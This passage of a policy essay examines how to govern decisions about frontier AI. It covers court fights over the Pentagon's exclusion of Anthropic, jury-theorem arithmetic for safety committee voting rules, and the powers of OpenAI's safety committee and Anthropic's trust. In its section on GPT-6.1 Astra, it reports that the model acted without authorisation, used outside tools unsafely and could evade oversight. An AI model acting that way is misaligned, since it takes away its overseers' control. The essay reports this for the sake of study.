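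Her finding on notice bears most directly on the argument for acting fast. Officials had misunderstood how the models work, and Anthropic could easily have corrected them if asked. The government showed no urgency that would have justified skipping this step, since the department itself decided when to install any new model. A week's delay would have let the department correct its main factual error at little risk.

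Giving the decisions to one executive also failed to produce the consistent policy that Hamilton expected from a single head. Within a few days, the same officials threatened to conscript Anthropic as essential to national security and banned it as a danger. On March 4, the day after the formal designation, Michael emailed Amodei that they were "very close here" to a contract. In April, senior White House officials were discussing collaboration on Mythos with Amodei.

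The department had made a separate designation under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Companies must challenge such designations in the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, which upheld this one by two votes to one on September 25. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains that the majority did not require hostile intent because the 2018 law covers risks from "any person", while section 3252 refers to an "adversary". In dissent, Judge Karen Henderson thought the 2018 law also required malice, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026).

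The two courts read much of the same record very differently:

| Point in dispute | District court, California | Appeals court majority, Washington |
|---|---|---|
| Why the government acted | To punish public criticism | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
| Anthropic's power over delivered models | None | Its training could still constrain operations |
| Claude's refusals at a health agency | A commercial version, since fixed | Evidence that Claude might refuse when needed |
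| Skipped procedures | Harmful error | Harmless error |

The majority's point about training is stronger than anything in Michael's memo. A company that shapes what a model will refuse keeps some influence over every copy, even copies it cannot reach, and an unexpected refusal during a battle could cost lives. But the same is true of every AI company that sells to the military. If this is enough to justify excluding a company, a secretary could exclude almost any supplier whose terms he disliked. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) reports that Anthropic, in asking the full court to rehear the case, said the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors.

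Court review was slow, but better than the review available in June. Lin issued a temporary injunction within a month of the president's order but took six months to reach a full ruling. In April, the appeals court refused to suspend the other designation. It weighed the financial harm to one company against having judges manage the military's supply of AI during an active conflict, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Courts often defer to the executive in wartime, so a check that relies on them is weakest when the president most wants to use the system.

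According to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation*, Lin's permanent injunction and the designation upheld in Washington both still stand, and defence contractors have to treat the designation as a current requirement. Anthropic asked for a rehearing on October 13. Foretek (2026) reported in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* that the government urged the court on November 18 to refuse. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably take the case, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. On November 20, Michael was still calling the company a supply chain risk on television, according to Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

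Hamilton's test of blame requires that it be clear who gave an order and that those responsible face consequences. Only the first requirement was met here, since nobody doubts who gave these orders. The courts could set the orders aside, but the officials who gave them kept their posts, and one soon received a wider role in AI policy.

### The accord and the Super Intelligence Force

On September 29, 2026, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The name follows an executive order issued the same day that tells federal agencies to replace the term "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence", according to STL.News' *Trump Creates 'Super Intelligence Force' for AI Policy* (2026). The companies promised internal controls, along with the auditor and board committee described earlier. No court can enforce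 the accord, which Trump called "morally binding", according to NDTV Profit.

On paper the accord leaves every decision with company leadership, since it lets neither the president nor the auditor stop a training run or a release. In practice it may constrain companies more, because they may fear the president's reaction if they break it, which is also why declining the government's voluntary review looks risky. But a president who enforces promises through fear can punish a company that has annoyed him and overlook the same breach at another. At least the White House published the accord. It had still not published the review framework under Trump's June executive order on September 9, when a group of advocates wrote to him asking for its release (ARI, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026).

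On October 4, Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Mint's *From Jay Clayton to Andrew Ferguson* names three other members: Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, Scott Kupor, who heads the federal personnel office, and Michael. All four have other senior jobs. Anthropic has to deal with a task force that includes the author of the memo it is fighting in court.

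The Force must consult companies and the public as well as coordinate agencies, and its report is to cover AI's risks and opportunities and the government's role. It is also expected to examine how companies report AI-related breaches and hacks, and how the government could respond better with its existing powers. The announcement doesn't authorize the Force to license or stop a model, but its members keep the powers of their own offices, and the president settles disagreements among them.

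Clayton told the *Wall Street Journal* that "the risk of not being first is high", according to Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?*. He may be right, but his group also has to advise on when a system is too dangerous to use, and someone who mainly fears coming second will tend to go ahead when in doubt. The most visible action since the signing was a meeting between administration officials and the accord's signers, which CNA reported. The Force's report is due around February 1, 2027.

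## Choosing a committee's size, members and voting rule

A committee takes longer to decide than one executive, but it gives several people a chance to catch a mistake. In 1785, the French mathematician Condorcet published his jury theorem, which covers majority votes between two options, one of which is right. If each member is right more than half the time, and the members make their mistakes independently, the majority becomes more reliable as the group grows.

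Suppose five members each judge correctly, 70% of the time, whether a model is safe to release. The majority is right if three, four or all five of them are right. Three can be right in ten different combinations, four in five, and all five in only one:

10 × 0.7³ × 0.3² + 5 × 0.7⁴ × 0.3 + 0.7⁵ = 0.309 + 0.360 + 0.168 = 0.837

The majority is therefore right 83.7% of the time. With three such members the figure would be 78.4%, with seven 87.4% and with nine 90.1%, so each extra pair adds less than the last. But the theorem also implies that if each of the five is right only 40% of the time, the majority is right 31.7% of the time, and it would be better to ask one of them.

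### How much delay a committee is worth

Suppose a wrong decision does 100 units of harm and each hour of delay does 1. One person who decides at once is wrong 30% of the time, so the average harm is 30 units. The committee is wrong 16.3% of the time, so the average harm is 16.3 units plus the harm from its delay. The committee is therefore the better choice if it needs less than 13.7 extra hours. In general, the longest worthwhile delay is the gain in accuracy times the harm from a mistake, divided by the harm from an hour of delay.

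The answer therefore depends heavily on the situation. If thieves are copying the model weights and each hour of delay causes a loss of 50 units, the committee has to finish within about 16 minutes. If the committee is deciding whether to begin a training run next month, an hour of delay causes almost no loss, so it can take days.

The calculation also assumes that members make mistakes independently, which is optimistic for people who read the same test results and trained in the same field. Suppose all five members share one judgement half the time, and that judgement is still right 70% of the time. The committee's accuracy is then halfway between 70% and 83.7%, or 76.8%, which justifies only about 6.8 hours of delay. If the members always share one judgement, the committee is no more accurate than a single member and doesn't justify any delay.

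Dietrich and Spiekermann, in *Jury Theorems*, argue that voters' independence and their competence are fundamentally in tension. On an AI committee, for example, a thorough briefing could make every member better informed, but an error in it would mislead all of them together. They defend the claim that larger groups are more reliable, but reject the conclusion that huge groups are infallible.

### Which mistakes the voting rule allows

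So far both kinds of mistake have counted equally, but releasing a dangerous model may be far worse than holding back a safe one. A committee can guard against the worse mistake by requiring more votes for release. The table uses the same five members, and its last two columns cover the case where they share one judgement half the time.

| Votes needed for release | Unsafe model passes | Safe model passes | Unsafe passes, judgement often shared | Safe passes, judgement often shared |
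|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three of five | 16.3% | 83.7% | 23.2% | 76.8% |
| Three of five, including the chair | 10.4% | 64.1% | 20.2% | 67.1% |
| Four of five | 3.1% | 52.8% | 16.5% | 61.4% |
| All five | 0.2% | 16.8% | 15.1% | 43.4% |

Requiring unanimity looks extremely safe if the five members judge independently, since an unsafe model passes only when all of them are wrong, but a safe model then passes only 17% of the time. If half the models that reach the committee are unsafe, a simple majority is the best rule as long as releasing an unsafe model is less than about 2.3 times as bad as blocking a safe one. Requiring four votes is best between 2.3 and 12.7 times, and unanimity is best above that. If only one model in ten is unsafe, the two thresholds rise to 21 and 114. Giving the chair a veto over release can be the best of these rules only if the chair is a better judge than the other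 members.

The last two columns are more worrying. When members often share a judgement, even a unanimous vote lets through 15% of unsafe models, because a fifth vote adds nothing if all five people make the same mistake. Beyond a certain point, a designer gains more from finding members who make different mistakes than from requiring more votes.

Developers can also resubmit a model after a refusal. If the committee judged it afresh each time, an unsafe model would have a 41% chance of passing within three attempts under a simple majority rule, and a 9% chance if release needed four votes. The committee should therefore require a changed model or new evidence before it votes again.

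### Ties, absences and defaults

Four independent members with the same 70% accuracy would split two against two about 26% of the time. If a tie blocks release, an unsafe model passes 8.4% of the time and a safe one 65.2%. If a tie allows release, those figures rise to 34.8% and 91.6%. If the chair instead has a casting vote, an extra vote that breaks ties, the four members are right 78.4% of the time. Three members are right just as often, but a committee may want a fourth for other reasons, such as expertise in a particular danger.

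A quorum is the number of members who must be present for a decision to count. Suppose a five-member committee needs a two-thirds vote to release a model, which means four votes. If the threshold applies only to members present and three attend, two votes are enough, and an unsafe model's chance of passing rises from 3.1% to 21.6%. Someone who schedules the meetings or can leave seats vacant can therefore weaken the rule without amending it. Requiring two thirds of all seats prevents this, but it lets members block a release by staying away.

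Every committee also needs a default for when it reaches no valid decision. At OpenAI, the default is release. The wording of the question matters as well. In both endings of *AI 2027*, the committee split 6–4, so a two-thirds requirement for continuing would have stopped the system, and a two-thirds requirement for stopping would have kept it running.

The default should be no for irreversible decisions, such as publishing weights. Choosing a default is harder for a service that is already running, because hospitals or banks may depend on it. A short automatic suspension that lapses unless the committee renews it might be a reasonable compromise.

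### Student committees that set interest rates

Nobody has run controlled trials of committees deciding whether to release frontier AI systems, and it is often unclear even afterwards whether a release was right. Economists have better evidence on committees setting interest rates, because they can give students a simulated economy and score every decision.

Alan Blinder came away from his time as vice chairman of the US Federal Reserve thinking that committees were slow to change course. Blinder and Morgan (2000) tested this in *Are Two Heads Better Than One?*, published as a journal article in 2005. They ran two experiments, each with 20 groups of five, mostly Princeton undergraduates. In the first, students drew balls from an electronic urn that began half red and half blue. At a random point the mix changed to 70:30, and they had to say which colour had become more common. They earned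 a fixed 40 points, plus 60 for the right answer, minus one for each draw by which they answered too early or too late.

In the second game, students set interest rates for 20 simulated quarters, trying to keep unemployment near 5% and inflation near 2%. Demand shifted at a random moment, and they had to detect the shift in noisy data. The students played both games alone and in their groups, so the same people were compared in both settings.

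In *Committees Versus Individuals* (2005), Bank of England economists Lombardelli, Proudman and Talbot then ran their own version at the London School of Economics. They put 170 students into 34 committees of five, and a computer set each committee's interest rate at the median of its members' votes. In *Leadership in Groups* (2008), Blinder and Morgan used the Princeton game again with 252 Berkeley undergraduates in groups of four or eight, some with a leader and some without.

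| Experiment | Average score alone | Average score in a group | Time to react, alone and in a group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Princeton, urn | 83.7 | 86.8 | 6.4 and 6.6 draws |
| Princeton, interest rates | 85.3 | 88.3 | 2.45 and 2.30 quarters |
| London, interest rates | 41 | 68 | Not reported |
| Berkeley, interest rates | 81.1 | 86.6 | About 3.3 quarters for both |

Groups did better every time. The London gap is so large partly because the scoring was harsher, and scores are not comparable between rows for that reason. The small differences in reaction time were not statistically significant.

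Blinder and Morgan measured speed by how much new data a group wanted before it acted, not by hours. That measure suits a central bank, where new figures arrive slowly and the length of the meeting hardly matters. They didn't time the urn game, but they were "quite certain" that groups took more time. The experiments show that committees need not demand more evidence than individuals, but they don't establish how many hours committees need to discuss it.

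The urn game is also a rough test of Condorcet's jury theorem. Students playing alone named the right colour 84.3% of the time. If five such players judged independently, their majority would be right 97% of the time. The real groups were right 89.3% of the time, about 40% of the predicted improvement. One likely reason for the shortfall is that everyone in a group saw the same balls, so an unlucky run of draws misled them all. Using the values assigned earlier to accuracy and delay, the groups' gain of five percentage points would justify five hours of delay.

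Half of the Princeton group rounds used majority rule and half required unanimity, but the quality of decisions was almost the same. Once three or four students agreed, the others nearly always went along immediately. This casts doubt on the 0.2% figure for unanimity, because a member who defers to the majority is no longer an independent check. Members with real responsibility might hold out longer than students who had just met, but a designer shouldn't rely on that.

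Lombardelli and colleagues looked more closely at why committees did better. Part of the gain came from outvoting poor players, whose wild choices could not move the median. The rest seems to have come from members learning by watching how others voted. Discussion didn't help. Committees that talked averaged 67 and silent ones 69, an insignificant difference. Committees also slightly outscored their best individual member, who averaged 65 when playing alone. That advantage disappears if the best member is judged by the final rounds, after everyone had practised. Even then, a committee beat everyone except its best player, who in real life is hard to identify beforehand.

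At Berkeley, the leader was the student who had scored highest alone. Leaders announced the group's decision, broke ties and earned double points, but groups with leaders did no better than groups without them. Ties were rare, presumably because the students talked until they agreed. Groups of eight beat groups of four by 2.3 points. After Blinder and Morgan allowed for differences in ability, the gap fell to 1.3 points and was barely significant.

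These results do not apply directly to an AI crisis. The students all wanted the same thing and knew exactly how the game would score them, while members of an AI committee may disagree about how much danger is acceptable. The students also practised the same game many times, with nobody's job or company at stake, and their simulated economy could not try to deceive them, as an AI system might. Blinder and Morgan warned that leadership might matter more in a crisis, or when members disagree about goals. The experiments are still evidence against the assumption that a committee must be indecisive. They also give some support to having about five members instead of one, but much less guidance on whether to have five or nine.

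### Groupthink and second-hand information

Groupthink is the tendency of a close-knit group to agree too early and stop looking for reasons it might be wrong. Lombardelli and colleagues summarise the psychologist Irving Janis's 1972 study of American foreign policy, which found that cohesive groups under a dominant leader could take decisions most members disagreed with, especially when short of time. They also cite experiments in which discussion pushed groups further in the direction most members already favoured. On complex tasks, the groups that performed best had often disagreed most at the start.

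Some central bank committees have had a dominant leader too. Blinder and Morgan cite an estimate that Arthur Burns, who chaired the Federal Reserve in the 1970s, had about as much influence on interest rate decisions as all the other committee members combined. At the Bank of England, by contrast, Mervyn King let his colleagues outvote him, partly to show that they could. An AI committee could easily guard against a dominant leader by having each member write down a vote and a reason before anyone speaks, and having the chair speak last. The silent committees in London suggest that it would lose little by this.

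A written vote does not help if every member formed their view from the same executive's briefing. Suppose four of the five members adopt the executive's judgement, which is right 70% of the time, and the fifth investigates independently with the same accuracy. Under majority rule the fifth member changes nothing, because the other four always win. If release requires unanimity, the fifth member can block it, which cuts the chance that an unsafe model passes from 30% to 9% but also cuts the chance that a safe one passes from 70% to 49%.

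Several scientists on the atomic bomb project later came to believe that inaccurate assessments of German and Soviet progress had driven the project's lack of caution, according to *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025). If a committee is told that a rival is two months behind when the gap is really two years, it can reason well and still take a risk it would otherwise have refused. The committee therefore needs its own access to intelligence on rivals' progress, as well as to the model.

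### A board for a single national project

Hastings-Woodhouse takes no position on whether the US government should take over the development of AGI, meaning AI that matches or exceeds people in all cognitive areas, and run it as one project. If it did, she would create a civilian-led board of technical experts. Congress would give the board legal power to decide whether the project could train large models at new levels of computing power and whether it could use them internally.

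Each model would have to pass a checkpoint before its main training, before the later training that refines it, before internal use, and whenever it gained access to more systems, data or computing power. At each checkpoint, the technical teams would present a safety case, a structured, evidence-based argument that the next step is safe. The model would go no further unless they made the case and the board approved it by a supermajority. A simple majority would be enough for less important, reversible decisions, such as adopting a new testing method.

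The proposal requires less approval to stop a training run than to resume one. The president could order a halt, and so could any technical employee, acting through a designated colleague. Longer pauses would need approval from increasingly senior people. A written justification would be due within about an hour, and the board would be involved a few hours later if the threat looked credible. Only the board could then decide whether to resume the run or extend the pause. This fits the delay calculation well, because the project doesn't have to wait for a committee while danger grows, and it can take longer to decide once the run has stopped.

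The board would also approve red lines on how much authority the project may give AI systems and how much they may speed up its research. Hastings-Woodhouse argues that if AI made research 30 times faster, people might need to spend at least 30 times as many hours reviewing it, so she wants a hard limit on the speed-up. Other thresholds would stop work when a model showed specified dangerous capabilities, but she admits that researchers don't yet know how to define or test for all of these. She doubts that anyone can write a full safety case for much more advanced models today, and accepts that her rules would probably delay the project.

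The proposal is strong on information. Board members would have the same access to data centres, documents and staff as on-site contractors. Technical teams would report to them at regular intervals, after each set increase in computing power, and whenever a listed capability appeared. A separate team would estimate the risk at each checkpoint. Another body, separate from the developers, would track foreign progress so that nobody could exaggerate it to justify going faster.

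Hastings-Woodhouse models appointments to the AI board on two nuclear bodies. The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board has up to five members, whom the president nominates and the Senate confirms, and no more than three may belong to one party. The Energy Department has to respond to the board's recommendations but can reject them. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's five members are appointed in much the same way, but it makes binding rules, and she wants the AI board to have binding powers too. She contrasts this with the Interim Committee of 1945, which only advised the president on atomic energy and heard from four physicists who weren't full members.

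She would select board members for their understanding of catastrophic AI risks, because many machine-learning researchers know little about them. This is a sensible test of competence, but she also cites a survey in which familiarity with these risks strongly predicted how serious people thought the risks were. Selecting for familiarity could therefore produce a board whose members lean the same way and make the same mistakes. It would help to include specialists in testing weapons systems, as she suggests, and to reserve a seat or two for people with a record of disagreeing with the other members.

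She does not specify the board's size, quorum or tie rule, or what share of votes makes a supermajority. A five-seat board with a two-thirds rule would need four votes, but a president who left two seats empty could reduce that to two unless the law counted empty seats too. Congress would have to set these rules in the statute, since the president would have an interest in both the project's success and the board's membership.

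The board's authority would also be limited, as far as possible, to technical safety. The president and other officials would decide how to use the system, partly so that the board would not become too powerful. Hastings-Woodhouse sets aside the wider danger of concentrated power, although she does want plans in case a group inside the project tries to seize control. A model designed to put the president's orders above the law might pass every checkpoint if it worked as designed.

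## Safety committees and trusts inside AI companies

No AI company has set up anything as powerful as the board Hastings-Woodhouse proposes. OpenAI has a committee that can block releases, Anthropic has a trust that elects directors, and their main rivals leave safety decisions largely to management. Nobody has publicly confirmed that any of these bodies ever stopped a model. One company's board used its strongest power, dismissing the chief executive, but had to take him back within five days.

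### OpenAI's board in November 2023

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit. It later created a for-profit company to raise money, but the nonprofit's board kept control of it. Investors could not elect the board, and Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion, had no seat. The directors chose their own successors, and a majority could dismiss the chief executive. Their legal duty was to the nonprofit's mission of making sure that AGI benefits all of humanity.

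On November 17, 2023, four of OpenAI's six directors dismissed Sam Altman. They were the company's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, and three people from outside the company: Adam D'Angelo, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley. The other two were Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, who resigned the same day. The board said Altman had not been "consistently candid" with it, but gave no examples.

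By Monday, Microsoft had offered jobs to Altman, Brockman and any colleagues who wanted to join them. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees, including Sutskever, signed a letter threatening to leave unless the board resigned. Many employees also had money at stake, because the crisis threatened a planned sale of their shares. Late on Tuesday, OpenAI announced that Altman would return under a new board. Only one of the four directors who had fired him, D'Angelo, kept a seat.

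The directors still had legal control of OpenAI when they gave in, but if they had held out, they would have controlled a company with hardly any staff. Microsoft already had a licence to use OpenAI's technology, so the staff who left could have continued the same work there. In practice, the final decision belonged to Altman and the employees willing to follow him, with Microsoft's support.

Forethought counts on employees' ability to refuse as a protection against an ambitious leader, but in this case it protected the leader from the board that was supposed to check him. Employees are a useful check only if they know what the leader has done and don't lose much by opposing him, and the board had told them almost nothing. Toner later gave examples of what the board had meant, including that the directors learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter. If the directors had published such reasons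 on the first day, they might have kept more of the staff on their side, though the employees would still have had their shares to think about.

The OpenAI crisis is weaker evidence about safety decisions than its fame suggests. WilmerHale, a law firm that OpenAI hired to review the affair, concluded in March 2024 that the directors had acted within their discretion when they fired Altman, and that they did so because they no longer trusted him, not because they were worried about product safety. They weren't trying to stop a particular model, and a narrower order, such as delaying one release by a month, would have given employees much less reason to revolt.

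### From an advisory committee to a power to halt releases

The new board created the Safety and Security Committee in May 2024. According to OpenAI (2024), it started with four directors, including Altman, and five of the company's technical and policy staff, so six of its nine members worked for OpenAI. It could only make recommendations to the full board. Altman would therefore help write the committee's advice, vote on it as a director, and carry it out as chief executive.

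The timing also raised doubts, because Sutskever and Jan Leike, another leading safety researcher, had left that month. Leike accused OpenAI of neglecting safety in favour of "shiny products", and Fortune (2024) suggested that Altman's place on the committee might draw scrutiny as a result. *Sam Altman is off of OpenAI's new safety board* (Morris, 2024) reported that he left the committee in September. Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, became the chair.

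The committee's legal position became stronger when OpenAI reorganised in October 2025. The company wanted to turn its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. According to Not For Private Gain, a coalition of the plan's critics, the first plan, from December 2024, would have separated the nonprofit from the business and devoted it to philanthropy. The attorneys general of Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, and California, where it is based, supervise charities. They agreed not to object to a revised plan that kept the nonprofit in control.

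The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists the main conditions. The safety committee belongs to the nonprofit. It can require safeguards, and it can halt a release even if the model is within the company's own risk thresholds. Its chair may not be a director of the for-profit company, but can attend all of that company's board meetings and must receive the same safety information as the company's directors. On safety and security, those directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests.

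A director who voted to release a model because OpenAI needed the revenue would break that last rule. But the rule would not stop a director who sincerely believed that quick release serves humanity, even if he had persuaded himself of this for financial reasons.

OpenAI's memorandum with the California Attorney General (2025) requires a contract between the nonprofit and the company that gives the committee "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security. Elsewhere the memorandum describes a power to halt releases, so it is unclear whether a release needs the committee's approval first or can go ahead unless the committee halts it. The contract may settle this, but OpenAI need not publish it, only give it to the attorney general.

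The memorandum is also vague about models that only OpenAI's staff use. The committee oversees safety practices in both "model development and deployment", and the approval right seems to cover both. But the strongest measure the memorandum explicitly lets the committee require is halting a release, with no mention of halting a training run or internal use. A determined committee could argue that the broader wording lets it stop those too. It would be better to settle this in the contract than to argue about it with the chief executive during an emergency.

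Neither agreement sets a quorum or a voting rule. The committee had four members in late 2025, so it could have split evenly, and the published terms do not specify whether a tie would block a release. The terms also give Kolter and the other members no special protection from removal. The nonprofit's board must notify California before it materially changes the committee's authority, but it could replace the members without changing that authority.

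### What the committee has done with its power

In an interview published days after the agreements, Kolter said the committee could "request delays of model releases until certain mitigations are met" (O'Brien, 2025). The agreements use stronger language than "request". Kolter also said the agreements largely confirmed powers the committee already had. He declined to say whether it had ever halted a release or required changes to one, because its proceedings are confidential.

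Companies have decent reasons for some of this secrecy. A published account of why the committee delayed a model might help attackers find weak safeguards, and members may speak more frankly in private. But disclosing only whether the committee had delayed a model, or how many delays it ordered each year, would reveal very little to an attacker. Without that information, outsiders cannot distinguish a committee that has quietly forced several changes from one that has approved everything.

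The release of GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 was the committee's hardest known test. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes Astra as its first model to reach the Critical level for cybersecurity. With the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI released it after strengthening protections against misuse.

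The committee had the final say on Astra's release, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI宣布知名AI末日论者加入董事会 安全审查持续收紧* (2026), a user-posted article on a Chinese news platform. If so, the committee must at least have allowed the release. But the article describes who held the power and gives no vote, date or conditions, so it is poor evidence of how the committee used that power. The committee may have insisted on some of the extra protections, or simply accepted those management offered.

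Paul Christiano joined the committee on September 9, six days after the launch. He helped develop the standard technique for training models on human feedback while at OpenAI, and later founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that studies how to keep AI under human control. Axios reported that he was joining the boards of both OpenAI's nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, and the company, but the foundation made him only a non-voting observer at the company.

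Christiano's appointment is good evidence that OpenAI will accept a critic on the committee. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that there is now a meaningful risk of AI progress leading to an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term". He did not think the industry, including OpenAI, was on track to reduce that risk to an acceptable level. He is less likely than most directors to share management's mistakes. But he has one vote, and he joined to help OpenAI improve, so he may be reluctant to lose his colleagues' goodwill by opposing a release they support.

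He also remained a senior adviser at the Commerce Department's testing centre. To avoid a conflict of interest, he must stay out of all matters involving OpenAI and all model evaluations. Because he joined OpenAI's committee, the government can no longer use his expertise to evaluate any company's models.

Christiano's arrival also helps OpenAI meet one of its promises. By late October 2026, the nonprofit had to have at least two directors, including Kolter, who did not also sit on the company's board. Christiano fits Delaware's wording, but California's memorandum, signed a year earlier, refers to a "current" director of the nonprofit, and he was not one then. California's attorney general may not care about this difference. Even with the requirement met, the two boards may overlap heavily, because the nonprofit's board is supposed to supervise the company but all except two of its directors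 can also sit on the company's board.

### Who shelved GPT-6.1 Astra

On September 28, 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned for October. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorisation and telling users accurately what it had done, according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. In tests, it sometimes continued without asking permission and used outside tools when that was unsafe, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. It was also less likely than earlier models to give up on hard tasks, and Jain presented the two results as a trade-off.

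Press accounts attribute the decision to OpenAI as a company and do not name the committee, the board or any executive as the decider. Under the company's Preparedness Framework, safety staff recommend and leadership decides, so leadership most likely shelved the model because of its own staff's tests. The committee may have been consulted, or may have pressed for this in private, but the case does not prove that it used its power.

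The decision still shows that management will sometimes hold back a product even when doing so hurts the business. OpenAI announced it the day before its developer conference, and some users promised to switch to Anthropic. A sceptic might reply that a company can easily skip version 6.1 when version 6 is already on sale, and that the publicity made its models sound formidable. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, considers the publicity theory and notes that investors were reacting badly to safety worries, which makes the theory less plausible.

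Shelving the release did not necessarily stop people inside OpenAI from using the model. Jain said that the company wants development to be safe as well, but has "an extremely high bar" for what it ships to users, as quoted in The Business Times' *OpenAI shelves release of new AI model that can evade human oversight*. OpenAI did not disclose whether it would keep testing the model internally, according to ITPro's *OpenAI won't release next Astra model over safety worries*, and it plans to build later versions on the same base model. A high bar for release does little to reduce the danger from agents running in OpenAI's own tests or training, which were involved in most of that year's incidents, including the July attack on Hugging Face.

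### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic's safeguard is less directly involved in individual decisions. The company is a public benefit corporation, and in September 2023 it announced the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of trustees with no financial stake in the company. The trust holds a special class of shares, used mainly to elect directors. It would initially elect one of five directors, and that number would grow over time and as Anthropic raised money, until the trust could elect a majority of the board.

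Anthropic selected the first five trustees. Trustees serve one-year terms and elect their successors after consulting the company. Christiano, one of the original five, left in 2024 to work for the government. He has now served on the safety bodies of both companies. By the end of 2025, the trust had chosen two of Anthropic's five directors: Jay Kreps, who runs the software company Confluent, and Reed Hastings, the co-founder of Netflix.

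The trustees cannot block a model. They receive advance notice of some major corporate actions, and they can replace the directors they have chosen. Once the trust has elected a majority of the board, that majority could order management to hold back a release or stop internal use, and it could dismiss the chief executive. It could act on all six of the decisions involved in controlling a frontier AI system, while OpenAI's committee has an explicit power over only one. But this would be slow, because a trustee alarmed by a model would have to persuade directors to act, or replace them with others who would.

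A large enough supermajority of shareholders can also change the trust's powers, even if every trustee objects. Anthropic called the trust an experiment and described these provisions as a "failsafe". The required majority rises as the trust gains power, but Anthropic did not give the percentages when it announced the provisions. Those percentages determine whether founders and employees have enough votes to stop outside investors from removing the trust. If founders and employees side with the investors, the people the trust is meant to restrain can decide whether it keeps its powers.

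There is a reasonable case for such a provision, because trustees who elect one another could become eccentric or captured, and without it nobody could correct them. A safer version would require the company to publish any change several months before it took effect, so that employees, customers and legislators could object.

The trust also has the same weakness as OpenAI's board in 2023. If its directors dismissed a popular chief executive, the staff could threaten to leave with him. The trust has never tried anything like this, so nobody knows whether its more careful legal design would help.

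### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

Google DeepMind has internal councils that review safety. In 2025, its chief operating officer co-chaired one, and its co-founder Shane Legg led another on the risks of AGI. These councils may be well informed, but they report to the management they advise. Meta's best-known independent body is its Oversight Board, whose members, as thevergetoday's *Openai independent safety board stop model releases* points out, are not company directors. It can overrule Meta on some decisions about what people may post, but has no say over the release of AI models. Mark Zuckerberg controls most of the votes at Meta, so he could replace any board that tried to stop him. Elon Musk controls xAI, which has announced no comparable body with the power to block models.

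All three companies signed the September accord, but the board committees it calls for would only review compliance with the accord, a much narrower job than approving releases.

### The two bodies compared

| | OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee | Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust |
|---|---|---|
| Who appoints members | The nonprofit's board | Anthropic at first, then the trustees |
| Information | The chair sees what company directors see on safety | Notice of some major corporate actions |
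| Staff | No guaranteed staff of its own; the nonprofit can call on company employees | Part-time trustees |
| Power over a release | Can halt it | Only through the directors it elects |
| Power over internal use | Can require safeguards; no explicit power to halt | Only through the directors it elects |
| Who can remove members or powers | The nonprofit's board | Other trustees, when terms end; a shareholder supermajority |
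| Publication | No duty to publish decisions | Choice of directors becomes public |

The committee is better placed than the trust to stop one dangerous product, because it can act on that product directly and its chair has a right to the relevant information. The trust has the advantage in changing a company's direction over several years. Neither has a strong claim to independent expertise. OpenAI's nonprofit can require the company to lend it employees without charge, and the nonprofit's board settles any dispute over how many it needs. This right is useful, but those employees still depend on OpenAI's management for their pay and promotion, so they may hesitate to tell the committee that their boss is wrong.

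### How independent the bodies are

Robert Weissman, of the consumer group Public Citizen, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control of OpenAI "is illusory", because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. He overlooks November 2023, when the nonprofit's board tried to impose its judgement and failed. That failure supports his conclusion more strongly than if the board had never tried.

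Others were more hopeful about the agreements. Robert Bartlett, a Stanford law professor, told LAist that the agreements set out a "pretty active role" for the committee. O'Brien reported that Nathan Calvin, of the AI policy group Encode, thought Kolter was a good choice and called himself "cautiously optimistic", particularly if the committee could hire staff. Calvin also warned that the commitments could turn out to be only words on paper. A year later, the committee's confidentiality makes it hard to tell whether his optimism or his warning proved right.

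David Robinson, who led OpenAI's work on safety transparency until he left in autumn 2026, thinks the problem goes beyond the committee. According to Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken*, he believes the company fixes problems only after they emerge, and he wants it to learn from fields such as nuclear engineering and aviation. If he is right, a committee that examines each finished model will keep finding out about failures that better engineering would have prevented. The committee would need to examine how the company trains and tests models. The agreements allow this, but it takes far more staff time than a vote on release.

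Jackson thinks OpenAI was right to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra, but that no private company should be making such decisions, because each gains by having the best model on the market and the firms that are behind have even more reason to take risks. He wants governments to assess models and decide whether they are safe to release. The order against Fable 5 suggests that this would bring its own problems, since officials can act hastily and on little evidence. But his concern about incentives remains, and it applies to any committee whose members depend on the company for their seats.

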